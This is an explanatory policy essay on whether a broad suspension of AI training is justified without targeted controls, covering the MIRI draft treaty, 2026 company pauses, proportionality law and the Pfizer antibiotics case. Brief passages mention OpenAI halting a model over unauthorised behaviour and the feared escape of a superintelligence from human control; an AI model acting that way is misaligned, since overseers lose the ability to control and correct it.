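# Whether a Broad Suspension of AI Training Is Justified When Targeted Controls Are Unavailable

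## What a broad suspension of AI training would stop

A broad suspension of AI training is a temporary ban on a whole class of the computing work that produces AI models. The ban defines the class by size or type, such as every training run above a certain amount of computation, and covers each run in it without requiring proof that the run is dangerous. The usual alternative is a targeted control, which restricts only a particular dangerous capability, use, user or activity. For example, a government that fears AI-assisted biological weapons would generally rather keep the relevant knowledge out of models than stop companies from training them. If no targeted control exists or works well enough, the government may have to choose between doing nothing and stopping the whole class.

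Proposals to suspend AI training reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, published a far more detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes a full draft treaty. In 2026 AI companies began to delay parts of their own work. Journalists tend to call all of these "pauses", though they range from a six-week delay at one company to a worldwide ban lasting decades.

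### Training a model and running it

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very long list of numbers, called weights. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. When someone types a question, the computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A training run sets the weights automatically. The computer measures how wrong the model's output is, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

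In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has the model predict what comes next in a vast collection of text. Most of the model's general knowledge and ability comes from this stage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that pretraining can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

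Post-training is everything the developer does to the weights after pretraining. In one common form, people score the model's answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In another, a program does the scoring, for example by checking whether the model's code runs correctly. Both are kinds of reinforcement learning. Post-training began as a finishing step, but developers now use it to make models more capable as well as to refine their behaviour, so a ban on pretraining alone would still allow some gains in capability.

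Running a finished model, called inference, does not change its weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do it. A ban on training therefore would not stop people from running a model whose weights are already public.

Developers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and call the total "compute". Training a model needs far more chips than running it. As a rule of thumb, producing one token takes about two operations for each weight in use, while training on one token takes about six, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each weight. The larger difference is in the number of tokens. Training a model that uses 40 billion weights for each token and learns from 12.5 trillion tokens takes 6 × 40 billion × 12.5 trillion operations, or 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues give the same figure for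 DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024. A 1,000-token answer from such a model takes 2 × 40 billion × 1,000 operations, or 8 × 10¹³, so the training run takes as many operations as about 37.5 billion answers.

A developer wants a large training run finished in months, so it spreads the work over thousands of chips, which must continually exchange results. Training therefore needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, as Scher and colleagues note. One copy of the finished model can answer questions on a single server or a few of them. A company with hundreds of millions of customers still needs many chips for inference, but those chips run separate copies of the model and need not be in the same building.

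Training is therefore the easiest stage of a model's development to notice. It takes place in a small number of very large facilities that use a great deal of power, while the finished model is a file.

### Five choices that fix the scope

A ban on "AI training" has no definite meaning until its drafters have settled five matters.

1. Which runs. The drafters can set a compute threshold, name an existing model as the yardstick, or single out a type of system, such as general-purpose models as opposed to ones that only fold proteins. Compute is the easiest of these to measure before a run starts. It is also only a stand-in for danger.
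2. Which stages. A ban on pretraining alone leaves a company free to move its chips to reinforcement learning on the models it already has. A ban that covers every change to the weights closes that route, but it also catches small adjustments that thousands of ordinary businesses make.
3. Whose. Commercial laboratories are the obvious subjects. Military programmes, universities and hobbyists also train models, and a rule that exempts the state's own projects gives a rival state little comfort.
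4. Where. A state can bind the companies under its law wherever they train, or the data centres on its soil whoever rents them. Each version leaves out something that the other one catches.
5. For how long. The ban can run to a fixed date or until somebody certifies that an exit condition holds.

The table applies these choices to the 2023 letter and to the MIRI treaty.

| Choice | Open letter, March 2023 | Treaty of Scher and colleagues, November 2025 |
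|---|---|---|
| Which runs | Systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model | All runs above 10²⁴ FLOP; runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval |
| Which stages | Training, with no distinction between stages | Pretraining and post-training, with a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training |
| Whose | All AI laboratories | Member states themselves and everyone under their jurisdiction |
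| Where | Everywhere, with governments to step in if the laboratories did not act quickly | All member states, led by the United States and China, with pressure on states outside |
| How long | At least six months | No end date; possibly decades |

The letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4," was its weak point as a legal text because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before the model exists. Inspectors could not have used training compute instead, because OpenAI had not disclosed the figure for GPT-4. The signatories were writing an appeal, not a statute, and they asked that the pause be public and verifiable without saying how. No major laboratory announced a pause in response.

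### The terms of the MIRI treaty

Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until somebody knows how to build it safely. They say they would rather limit training according to the capabilities of the resulting system. They chose a broader limit on training compute because no one can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Their draft also creates a legal presumption that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence, whatever the developer's real purpose.

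The treaty's limits depend on how much compute a training run uses. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must report the run in advance to an international technical body, including its code, data and estimated compute. Inspectors representing the United States and China, physically present at the facility, must then approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. Above 10²⁴, the treaty bans the run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster they would allow outside monitored facilities, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Those chips cost roughly $500,000 in total in 2025.

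A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, and the draft treats any further training of a model from before the treaty as post-training. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and the weights of many of them were public. The cap covers these models because states can stop people from improving them on a large scale, even though they cannot stop people from using them.

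The treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is low enough to forbid training some existing models again. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. They call their numbers best guesses, and the technical body could propose revisions. Its director could also change the numbers immediately for thirty days if delay would endanger security.

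The ceiling is so low because of algorithmic progress, the improvements in method that let developers reach the same ability with less compute. It is based on an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a run of 10²⁴ operations could match one that took 9 × 10²⁴ at the start, nearly twice what gpt-oss-120B required. A cap on compute alone would therefore limit ability less each year, and sudden advances could weaken it faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

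For that reason the treaty restricts research as well as training. The restricted research includes:

- better methods for training general-purpose systems, where these would greatly raise ability or cut the compute needed
- methods for spreading a training run across many unmonitored sites
- advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient ones.

Officials would classify each restricted research activity as either allowed under monitoring or prohibited. Member states could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea but argue that it is unavoidable here. Of the draft's provisions, this one departs furthest from the 2023 letter, whose signatories objected to ever larger models but wanted other AI research to continue.

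Much AI work would remain legal under the draft treaty. People could keep using existing versions of services such as ChatGPT, and factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors can track the chips and see what they are used for. Research on particular applications (medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials, climate models, robots for specific tasks) would also remain legal, and the draft encourages it. The technical body could license training runs above the ceiling for purposes such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. The treaty is therefore partly targeted, but it reverses the burden of proof. Large-scale training is unlawful until an authority accepts that a particular use is safe, whereas under a targeted control training is lawful until an authority identifies a danger.

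The permission for inference is the most outdated provision. It rests on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models did not seem capable enough for running them to bring superintelligence much closer. In November 2026 Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. If models already help build their successors faster, a state that froze training in December 2026 but left inference alone would allow far more AI development to continue than the drafters had in mind. Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem and argue for stopping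 before such models exist, because controls on inference would have to be more invasive once they do.

### One company, one state or all of them

What a suspension can achieve depends largely on who imposes it. A company can stop its own training whenever it likes, but it can restart just as easily, and its competitors are free to continue. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and again in September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers voiced safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Halting a rollout keeps a model from the public, but the model has already been trained and its weights exist.

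On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, which had planned to begin pretraining its next model that month, would now wait until January. The company wanted the extra time, at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and to work on the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces in full the paragraph announcing the delay. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI reported that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

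By the five choices, this pause is about as narrow as one can be, since it covers one run, one stage and one company. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued inside Anthropic, and that Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that this research would make up some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers had moved from expanding the models' capabilities to work on safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them. The delay therefore changed what employees worked on as well as the schedule, and its length in weeks doesn't measure that change.

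Besides postponing pretraining, Anthropic had stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). It had also delayed its own staff's full use of one frontier model and introduced a 14-day wait before any new model may help to build the next, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

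| Announced in 2026 | Company | What stopped | What went on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September | OpenAI | Rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI kept the trained model | KTVU |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale internal research | UA.News |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models; full internal use of one of them | Use of models already on the market | UNN |

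In each of these cases, the company chose what to stop, judged for itself whether the reason for stopping had passed, and could change its mind. None of them is a broad suspension in the sense of a rule that binds a class of developers.

A state can stop all the competitors under its jurisdiction at once, which a company cannot do, but it cannot stop foreign development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if both countries halted without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A year later, Amodei gave a similar figure for the American lead, rarely more than six to twelve months. These estimates cover only the time a follower needs to reach the point where the leader stopped, not how quickly it would advance from there. Scher and colleagues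 say it is unclear how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence.

Only an agreement among states would stop other developers from catching up while one company or country suspends training. In its draft agreement, MIRI therefore accepts inspectors, research bans and sanctions that no company or single government could impose on the world.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe development is possible. The first reason has much less force against a pause that China also observes than against one by Anthropic or the United States alone. The blogger thezvi interprets the objection the same way in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and asks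 Amodei to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would not, his case rests on the benefits and on his confidence in safety, and thezvi finds no argument in the essay for that confidence. The complaint is fair, because Amodei's argument about rival states leaves unclear what he thinks of a treaty.

### Slowing down, and where governments stand

Many companies and researchers asked in 2026 for AI development to slow down, not stop. In July the statement "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools to slow development but not for a pause. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models, so that work on the risks has time to keep up. His November essay turned this into principles for an American law, one of which would block the training or deployment of models that pass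 certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. That rule would stop only companies that had fallen behind on safety, whereas a broad suspension would stop them all. A few hours after that essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, UA.News reported. Their proposal would also limit capability without halting training.

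The American and Chinese governments have not gone as far. In September 2026 they took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents and towards further talks. That month the White House also drew up its Accord on Super Intelligence with leading technology companies. The accord is voluntary, and Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company with an employee's access. Neither measure limits anyone's training, and Amodei's principles for a federal law were still one executive's proposals at the beginning of December.

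Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt, so they proposed building up to the treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. An incident hotline would fit in the first stage. The last stage would require each government to let the other's inspectors into its data centres and give them the power to refuse a training run.

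## The proportionality test and the argument for a suspension

A government that suspended all large training runs would restrict many developers without showing that any particular run was dangerous. Courts in Europe and in many countries elsewhere use a four-step proportionality test to judge whether such a restriction is lawful.

1. Legitimate aim: the state must pursue an end that the law permits.
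2. Suitability: the measure must contribute to that end.
3. Necessity: there must be no less restrictive measure that would achieve the end as well.
4. Balance: the good that the measure does must outweigh the harm it causes.

German administrative courts developed the test in the nineteenth century to limit police powers. The Federal Constitutional Court has applied it to legislation since the 1950s, and the EU's courts adopted it as a general principle of EU law. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a case about antibiotics in animal feed, the Court of First Instance gave the usual European wording. A measure must not exceed what is appropriate and necessary for its aim, the authorities must choose the least onerous of several appropriate measures, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim. Lawyers differ on the number of steps, and *Limited Review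 in Balancing Fundamental Rights* notes that the traditional version treats the legitimate aim as part of suitability.

### How the steps work in German law

In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy explains the test by distinguishing rules from principles. A rule requires something definite, and people either comply with it or do not. A principle, such as freedom of expression or the protection of health, requires the state to realise it as far as the facts and competing principles allow. Suitability and necessity rule out losses to a principle that the state could have avoided. Balance deals with the losses that remain because two principles really conflict.

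Courts seldom find a law unsuitable, since almost any measure advances its aim a little. One exception was a German law that required people to pass a shooting exam to get a falconry licence. Falconry doesn't involve shooting skill, so the state could have dropped the requirement without hindering its aim.

Courts decide more cases on necessity. Germany banned sweets made of puffed rice because shoppers might take them for chocolate. The Constitutional Court struck down the ban because a label would have protected shoppers equally well. In the dispute over AI training, critics likewise propose replacing a ban on a whole class with a narrower measure aimed at the actual harm. The judges had an easy task because everybody knows what a label does, whereas a government choosing among controls on AI has much less evidence about how well each one works.

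For the last step, Alexy proposes a "Law of Balancing", which says that the more a measure damages one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. His example is a case about *Titanic*, a satirical magazine that called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court regarded damages as a serious interference with free expression. It found them disproportionate for the first insult, which it thought moderately harmful at most because the magazine had made similar jokes about several people's names. It let the damages for the second insult stand because it thought that insult seriously harmful.

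Alexy also expresses the comparison as a formula:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

I₁ is how severely the measure interferes with the first principle, A₁ is that principle's general importance, and R₁ is how reliable the evidence about the interference is. The denominator has the same three quantities for the harm to the second principle if the state does not act. One scale he suggests scores a light interference as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4. The first principle prevails if W is above 1, and the second prevails if W is below 1. If W is exactly 1, the legislature may decide either way.

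Suppose a court gives equal general importance to the first principle, the freedom to train models, and the second, the protection of life. A suspension would certainly interfere with the freedom, and the court rates that interference as serious. The harm a suspension might prevent is also serious, but the forecast of that harm is only plausible, so the court counts its reliability as one half. W is then 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and the developers win. If the court instead rates a temporary suspension as a moderate interference, W is 1 and the choice belongs to the legislature.

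The example also exposes a weakness of the scale. It has no grade above "serious", so the deaths of millions of people weigh no more than a grave injury to one. Alexy says that the numbers stand for judgements a court must defend by argument. Judges could therefore add higher grades, but they would have to argue for how much higher a catastrophe should rank. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* also disputes his account as a description of German law, arguing that it only partly fits the Constitutional Court's decisions and does not fit those that strike down a statute.

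### American standards of review

American constitutional law has no single proportionality test. Courts choose among several standards of review, and the choice often decides the case. They apply strict scrutiny when a law burdens a fundamental right or restricts speech because of its content, and the government must show that the law is the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. They apply rational-basis review to ordinary economic regulation, and uphold a law if legislators could reasonably have thought it served a legitimate purpose. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription, although it accepted that the law might be needless and wasteful in many cases.

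Intermediate scrutiny lies between the two and applies to laws that burden speech without regard to its content. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court let New York City control the sound equipment at concerts in Central Park. The city did not have to choose the least restrictive means, as long as its rule served a substantial interest that the city could not have served as well without it.

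| Standard | Interest the state needs | Less restrictive alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| European proportionality | Legitimate | The state must choose the least onerous measure that works |
| Strict scrutiny | Compelling | The state must use the least restrictive means |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Important | They matter only if the law burdens substantially more speech than it needs to |
| Rational basis | Legitimate | They do not matter |

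If training is only an industrial process, rational-basis review applies, and a suspension enacted by Congress would probably survive. Developers would claim that the First Amendment protects training. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a reply to the 2023 open letter, describes a "good (though untested) argument" that a company has a First Amendment right to train a model on data it has lawfully obtained, because the amendment protects the receipt of information. The article predicts an immediate court challenge to any moratorium and says that no federal or state agency has clear authority to impose one. An agency that tried would also have to give adequate reasons. In 2010, a federal judge blocked the first moratorium on deep-water drilling because its reasons were inadequate.

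If judges accepted that training is speech, the standard of review would still depend on how the law defined the training it suspended. A compute threshold applies regardless of what the model learns, so the government could argue for intermediate scrutiny. A law against training models on virology papers would single out a subject, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. American speech law could therefore make a targeted control harder to defend than a broad suspension, even though the necessity step of the proportionality test favors narrower measures.

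The nearest precedents concern encryption software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but that intermediate scrutiny applies when the government regulates what the code does. Developers would have a weaker claim for model weights than programmers had for source code, because people cannot read weights to learn an idea. Their claim would be stronger if the government required permits, since American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to speak.

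### Conditions for coercion in public health

Public health officials have long had to decide when they may restrict people who have done nothing wrong. Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, set five conditions for overriding a value such as liberty or privacy:

- effectiveness: the measure will probably protect public health
- proportionality: its probable benefits outweigh what it infringes
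- necessity: no less troubling strategy would reach the goal
- least infringement: officials restrict people no more than the goal requires
- public justification: officials explain the infringement to the people it affects, in terms those people could accept.

These conditions overlap heavily with the legal test, but Childress and colleagues are more explicit about evidence. Suppose officials could either pay tuberculosis patients to complete their treatment or detain them until they do. Whoever proposes detention bears the burden of moral proof and must have a good-faith belief, supported by reasons, that coercion is necessary. In many cases, though, officials need not try the milder measure first. Similarly, a government would not have to wait for a targeted control on AI to fail, but it would have to explain why it expected the control to fail.

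Childress and colleagues also prefer selective programmes to universal ones when selective ones would achieve the goal. They reject universal HIV screening, even if voluntary, but consider mandatory screening of all donated blood easy to justify. A rule can therefore cover every member of a class if the class closely matches the danger. Training runs above a compute threshold are a much looser match than donated blood, because some large runs are harmless and some smaller ones are dangerous.

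An AI suspension would be hard to justify publicly because much of the evidence would come from confidential company tests or intelligence agencies. Officials might also have to withhold details that could help somebody build a weapon. They could still publish their reasoning and let independent experts inspect the evidence they withheld.

### The argument in five premises

With these tests in view, the argument for a broad suspension runs as follows.

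1. Further training risks grave harm that the state may prevent.
2. A suspension would materially reduce that risk.
3. No narrower measure available in time would reduce it about as much.
4. The harm averted outweighs the cost.
5. The suspension gives way once a narrower measure is ready.

Therefore the state may suspend that class of training for as long as the premises hold.

The first four premises correspond to the four steps of the test. The fifth reapplies the necessity step at every later date, since a restriction that was necessary in January may be unnecessary by June. The conclusion is that the state is permitted, but not required, to act, so a legislature that found the two sides evenly matched could decline to act without violating the test.

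Some people who deny premise 1 think training harms nobody and all the danger lies in how people use finished models. They can still support controls on use, but they must explain how a state would control the use of a model after someone steals or publishes its weights. Others deny that advanced models pose a grave danger. They give up the main reason for targeted controls as well as for a suspension, and they must explain why Anthropic postponed a training run to work on security and alignment. The delay doesn't show how great the danger is, but the company gave up time in a close race to do that work.

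Someone who denies premise 2 holds that equally dangerous systems would arrive at about the same time anyway, whether from foreign developers, methods that need less compute or existing models. Brookings makes this kind of objection to an American moratorium, which would have no force abroad and would be hard to enforce at home. The objection is much weaker against a treaty that China also observes and inspectors enforce. It also applies to many targeted controls, because a foreign laboratory beyond the reach of an American suspension would also be beyond the reach of an American rule on training data.

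Anyone who denies premise 3 has to name a narrower measure, show that it would be ready in time, and argue that it would remove most of the danger. A general preference for targeted regulation isn't enough. Amodei's proposed law is a real candidate because it would block only models whose safety and security had not kept up with their capabilities, but it would depend on tests that can detect that shortfall.

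A person can coherently accept the first three premises and deny the fourth. They would concede that the danger is grave and that nothing milder than a suspension would reduce it about as much, but would run the risk anyway. Brookings lists drug development, medical diagnosis, climate modelling and education among the fields where a halt would delay benefits, and some of those delays would lead to deaths. Anyone who takes this position should be willing to say how large the danger would have to be before they would support a suspension. Some legal theorists object that nobody can weigh liberty against safety because the two have no common unit. But a government that refuses to weigh them still has to decide whether to allow the training, and *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* points out that the objection has practical force only if there is a convincing alternative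 to balancing.

People who want to end large-scale training permanently reject premise 5 because they would keep a ban even if good targeted controls existed. They need a separate argument, since the lack of such controls supports only a temporary measure. Opponents of any suspension also dispute premise 5, because they doubt that officials would lift it. Brookings expected a six-month moratorium to end in disagreement over whether to extend, lift or replace it, which would leave companies unable to plan. If governments cannot be trusted to end a suspension, the harm weighed in premise 4 must include the chance that it lasts for many years.

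### How good an alternative must be

The argument depends heavily on the words "about as much" in premise 3. Alexy compares measures that are "broadly speaking, equally suitable", while the judges in the puffed-rice case called a label equally effective. If an alternative had to match a suspension exactly, almost none would qualify, and the necessity step would rule out hardly anything. A ban on a whole class will nearly always prevent some harm that a narrower rule misses, if only because officials make mistakes when they sort the dangerous cases from the rest.

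A looser standard has the opposite fault. If a control that achieves 90 per cent of the reduction in risk counts as good enough, the state must accept the other 10 per cent for the sake of developers' freedom. That may be reasonable for financial fraud, but it is much harder to accept for a pandemic, because a tenth of a very large risk can still be grave.

The best solution is to use the necessity step only to reject suspensions that offer no significant extra protection, and to judge the remaining cases at the balancing step. The government would then compare the suspension with the best narrower measure instead of with doing nothing, and weigh the additional harm it would prevent against the additional burden it would impose. A suspension that seems clearly justified when compared with inaction can be hard to justify if a narrower control would prevent most of the same harm.

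The comparison must also include combinations of measures. If secure storage of weights, tests before release and checks on customers would together close most of the gaps, a government cannot reject each one just because it leaves a gap on its own.

Governments can distort the comparison by how they define their aim. If the aim is to stop models from becoming more capable, only a halt to training and related work will achieve it, and every targeted control fails by definition. German officials could have saved the puffed-rice ban in the same way, by declaring that their aim was a market without puffed-rice sweets. The aim should instead describe the harm to be reduced, such as the chance that somebody uses a model to make a biological weapon. Scher and colleagues do name a harm, the building of superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe, but training leads to it so directly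 that few narrower measures could prevent it. Their argument for necessity is strong if one shares that fear, but it gives a government worried only about weapons little reason to suspend training.

Some proposals reduce a different risk and so are not alternatives. Alpharma, an American drug company, argued that resistance in humans comes mainly from the overuse of antibiotics in human medicine, and that the EU should have limited their sale without a prescription before it banned one in animal feed. The Court of First Instance replied that overuse in human medicine was a separate risk, and that a measure against it could supplement the ban but not replace it. Similar reasoning applies to better vaccines and stronger computer security. They are worth having with or without a suspension of AI training, and they weaken the case for one only to the extent that they reduce the same harm.

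### Who has to prove what: Pfizer v Council

When nobody can settle the facts, the side that bears the burden of proof usually loses. A government could never suspend training in time if it had to prove that the next generation of models would cause a disaster, and developers could never resume training if they had to prove that no disaster was possible. The EU's courts faced a similar problem in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), decided in September 2002 on the same day as the Alpharma case.

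European farmers used to mix small doses of antibiotics into animal feed to make the animals grow faster. Scientists had warned since the 1970s that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and pass the resistance on to humans, so that the drugs would no longer cure people. In December 1998 the Council, the EU body of national ministers, banned four antibiotics as feed additives and left four others on the market. Nobody had proved that the additives caused resistance in humans, but the Council relied on the precautionary principle, which allows an authority to act against a serious risk before the science is certain. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, one of the banned antibiotics, asked the court to annul the ban.

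Pfizer could point to the EU's own experts. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, recounts that in July 1998 the scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned the drug. The committee said it could not fully assess the risk without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats with new evidence of such transfer, but the committee replied that it added nothing new.

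The court still upheld the ban. According to its press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), an authority need not wait until a risk is fully apparent, but it cannot act on "mere conjecture" or insist on zero risk. It must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allows. Politicians then decide how much risk is acceptable. They may depart from their experts' conclusions, but Segnana explains that they must give reasons of at least the same scientific quality.

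In effect, the court divided the burden of proof. The authorities had to produce evidence of a real risk. The companies then had to show that the authorities had made a manifest error, or that a less onerous measure would have worked. Alpharma suggested phasing its drug out gradually, but could not show how that would achieve the aim when resistance is virtually irreversible once established.

The court also let the authorities ban Alpharma's product, bacitracin zinc, although the scientific committee had given no opinion on it and researchers had studied it very little. It accepted the ban because the product belonged to a class, the antibiotics used both in feed and in human medicine, and research on other members of that class had shown how resistance spreads. A compute threshold depends on a similar inference from the models that researchers have tested to models that do not yet exist.

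The EU's antibiotics ban was far more targeted than a suspension of training would be, because it covered one use of four products and doctors could go on prescribing them. The court also noted that farmers do not strictly need antibiotics to raise animals. Developers, however, have no substitute for training if they want a better model. The evidence differs too, since scientists had observed resistance passing between bacteria, but nobody has observed a superintelligence escaping human control. To justify a suspension, a government would need test results, incidents and a credible account of how they could lead to the feared harm. The closest similarity is that the damage may be permanent, since nobody can recall model weights that strangers have copied.

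*Pfizer* is also a precedent that is lenient towards the authorities. *Antibiotics, the Precautionary Principle and the Court of First Instance* criticises the judges for not holding the authorities strictly to the court's own requirements, including a thorough risk assessment. Other areas of EU law put more of the burden on the authorities. The Court of First Instance annulled the European Commission's withdrawal of several anti-obesity drugs from the market, and a later judgment on the same legislation, available on Lexploria, states that an authorisation must remain in force unless the Commission establishes one of the grounds for withdrawal listed in the law.

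A divided burden makes more sense for a suspension of AI training than either extreme. The government should have to support premises 1 and 2 with the best evidence available and explain why the known alternatives are inadequate. Developers who object should then have to identify a specific alternative and disclose how well it performs, because they hold most of the information about their own models and safeguards. Doubt that comes only from a company's refusal to disclose should not count in its favour.

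### Precaution against the suspension

The usual objection to the precautionary principle is that people can invoke it against every option. The best-known critic to make this objection is Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar. If a possible grave harm is enough reason to forbid something, the principle forbids further training, because a model might cause a catastrophe. It also forbids the suspension, which might delay a cure or leave the most capable systems to a hostile state. Winter and Bullock add in *Radical Optionality* that strict rules may drive AI development to places with less oversight, and that a principle that starts from uncertainty about the risks gives little guidance on what to regulate.

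Alpharma made the same objection about antibiotics. It argued that without bacitracin zinc more chickens would fall ill, that farmers would then treat them with stronger drugs that mattered more to human medicine, and that the ban would increase the risk it was meant to reduce. The judges examined the evidence from Sweden, which had banned antibiotic growth promoters in 1986. Swedish farms had significant animal health problems for three years, then overcame them through better hygiene, and their total antibiotic use fell. The judges accepted that countries with more intensive farming might do worse. They also cited evidence that low doses over a long period can promote resistance more than short, full-strength treatment does. The remaining uncertainty did not make the ban manifestly inappropriate, so the choice belonged to the legislature.

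*Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* (2020) examines cases in which European litigants use precaution in the other direction, against rules that they say protect the public too little. Because both sides can invoke the principle, it cannot settle a dispute between them, but it can still govern what counts as evidence. An authority may take a serious risk into account before anyone has proved it, provided that the evidence amounts to more than conjecture. The same standard must apply to the dangers of a suspension, so a government that counts a plausible but unproven route from training to catastrophe must also count one from a suspension to a dangerous foreign lead. Precaution thus helps to establish premise 1, that training risks grave harm, but it does not settle the weighing in premise 4.

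A state can lift a suspension but cannot undo a catastrophe, which is a good reason to favour a suspension when the two risks are otherwise similar. This argument is weaker if rivals continue to train, because a lost lead may be permanent. It is also weaker if the suspension delays medical treatments, because people who die in the meantime do not benefit when training resumes. It has almost no force if the suspension is unlikely ever to end.

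Winter and Bullock recommend that governments prepare for several outcomes. Their proposals include reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, definitions that officials can update quickly and the capacity to test models before release. They expect these measures to impose only negligible burdens on companies. Such preparation makes a later suspension less likely to be necessary, because it gives officials the means to act more narrowly. If officials neglect it, they may later have no targeted control to use, and that would be partly their own fault. The public would still need protection, and those officials would owe it a serious effort to build the missing controls during the suspension.

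## Targeted controls on what models learn and how they are used

A developer worried about a dangerous ability can try to keep a model from learning it, remove it afterwards, stop training when it appears, or limit who may use the finished model. Premise 3 holds that nothing milder than a suspension would reduce the danger about as much, so it is false if any of these controls would. A control that works well on a company's own servers may do nothing once someone else has a copy of the model's weights.

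### Why dangerous abilities are hard to single out

In pretraining, a model gains whatever abilities help it predict the text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that pretraining gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately". They give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that learned basic French from stray sentences in a few of its English training documents. Sorting the documents by language would have missed those sentences.

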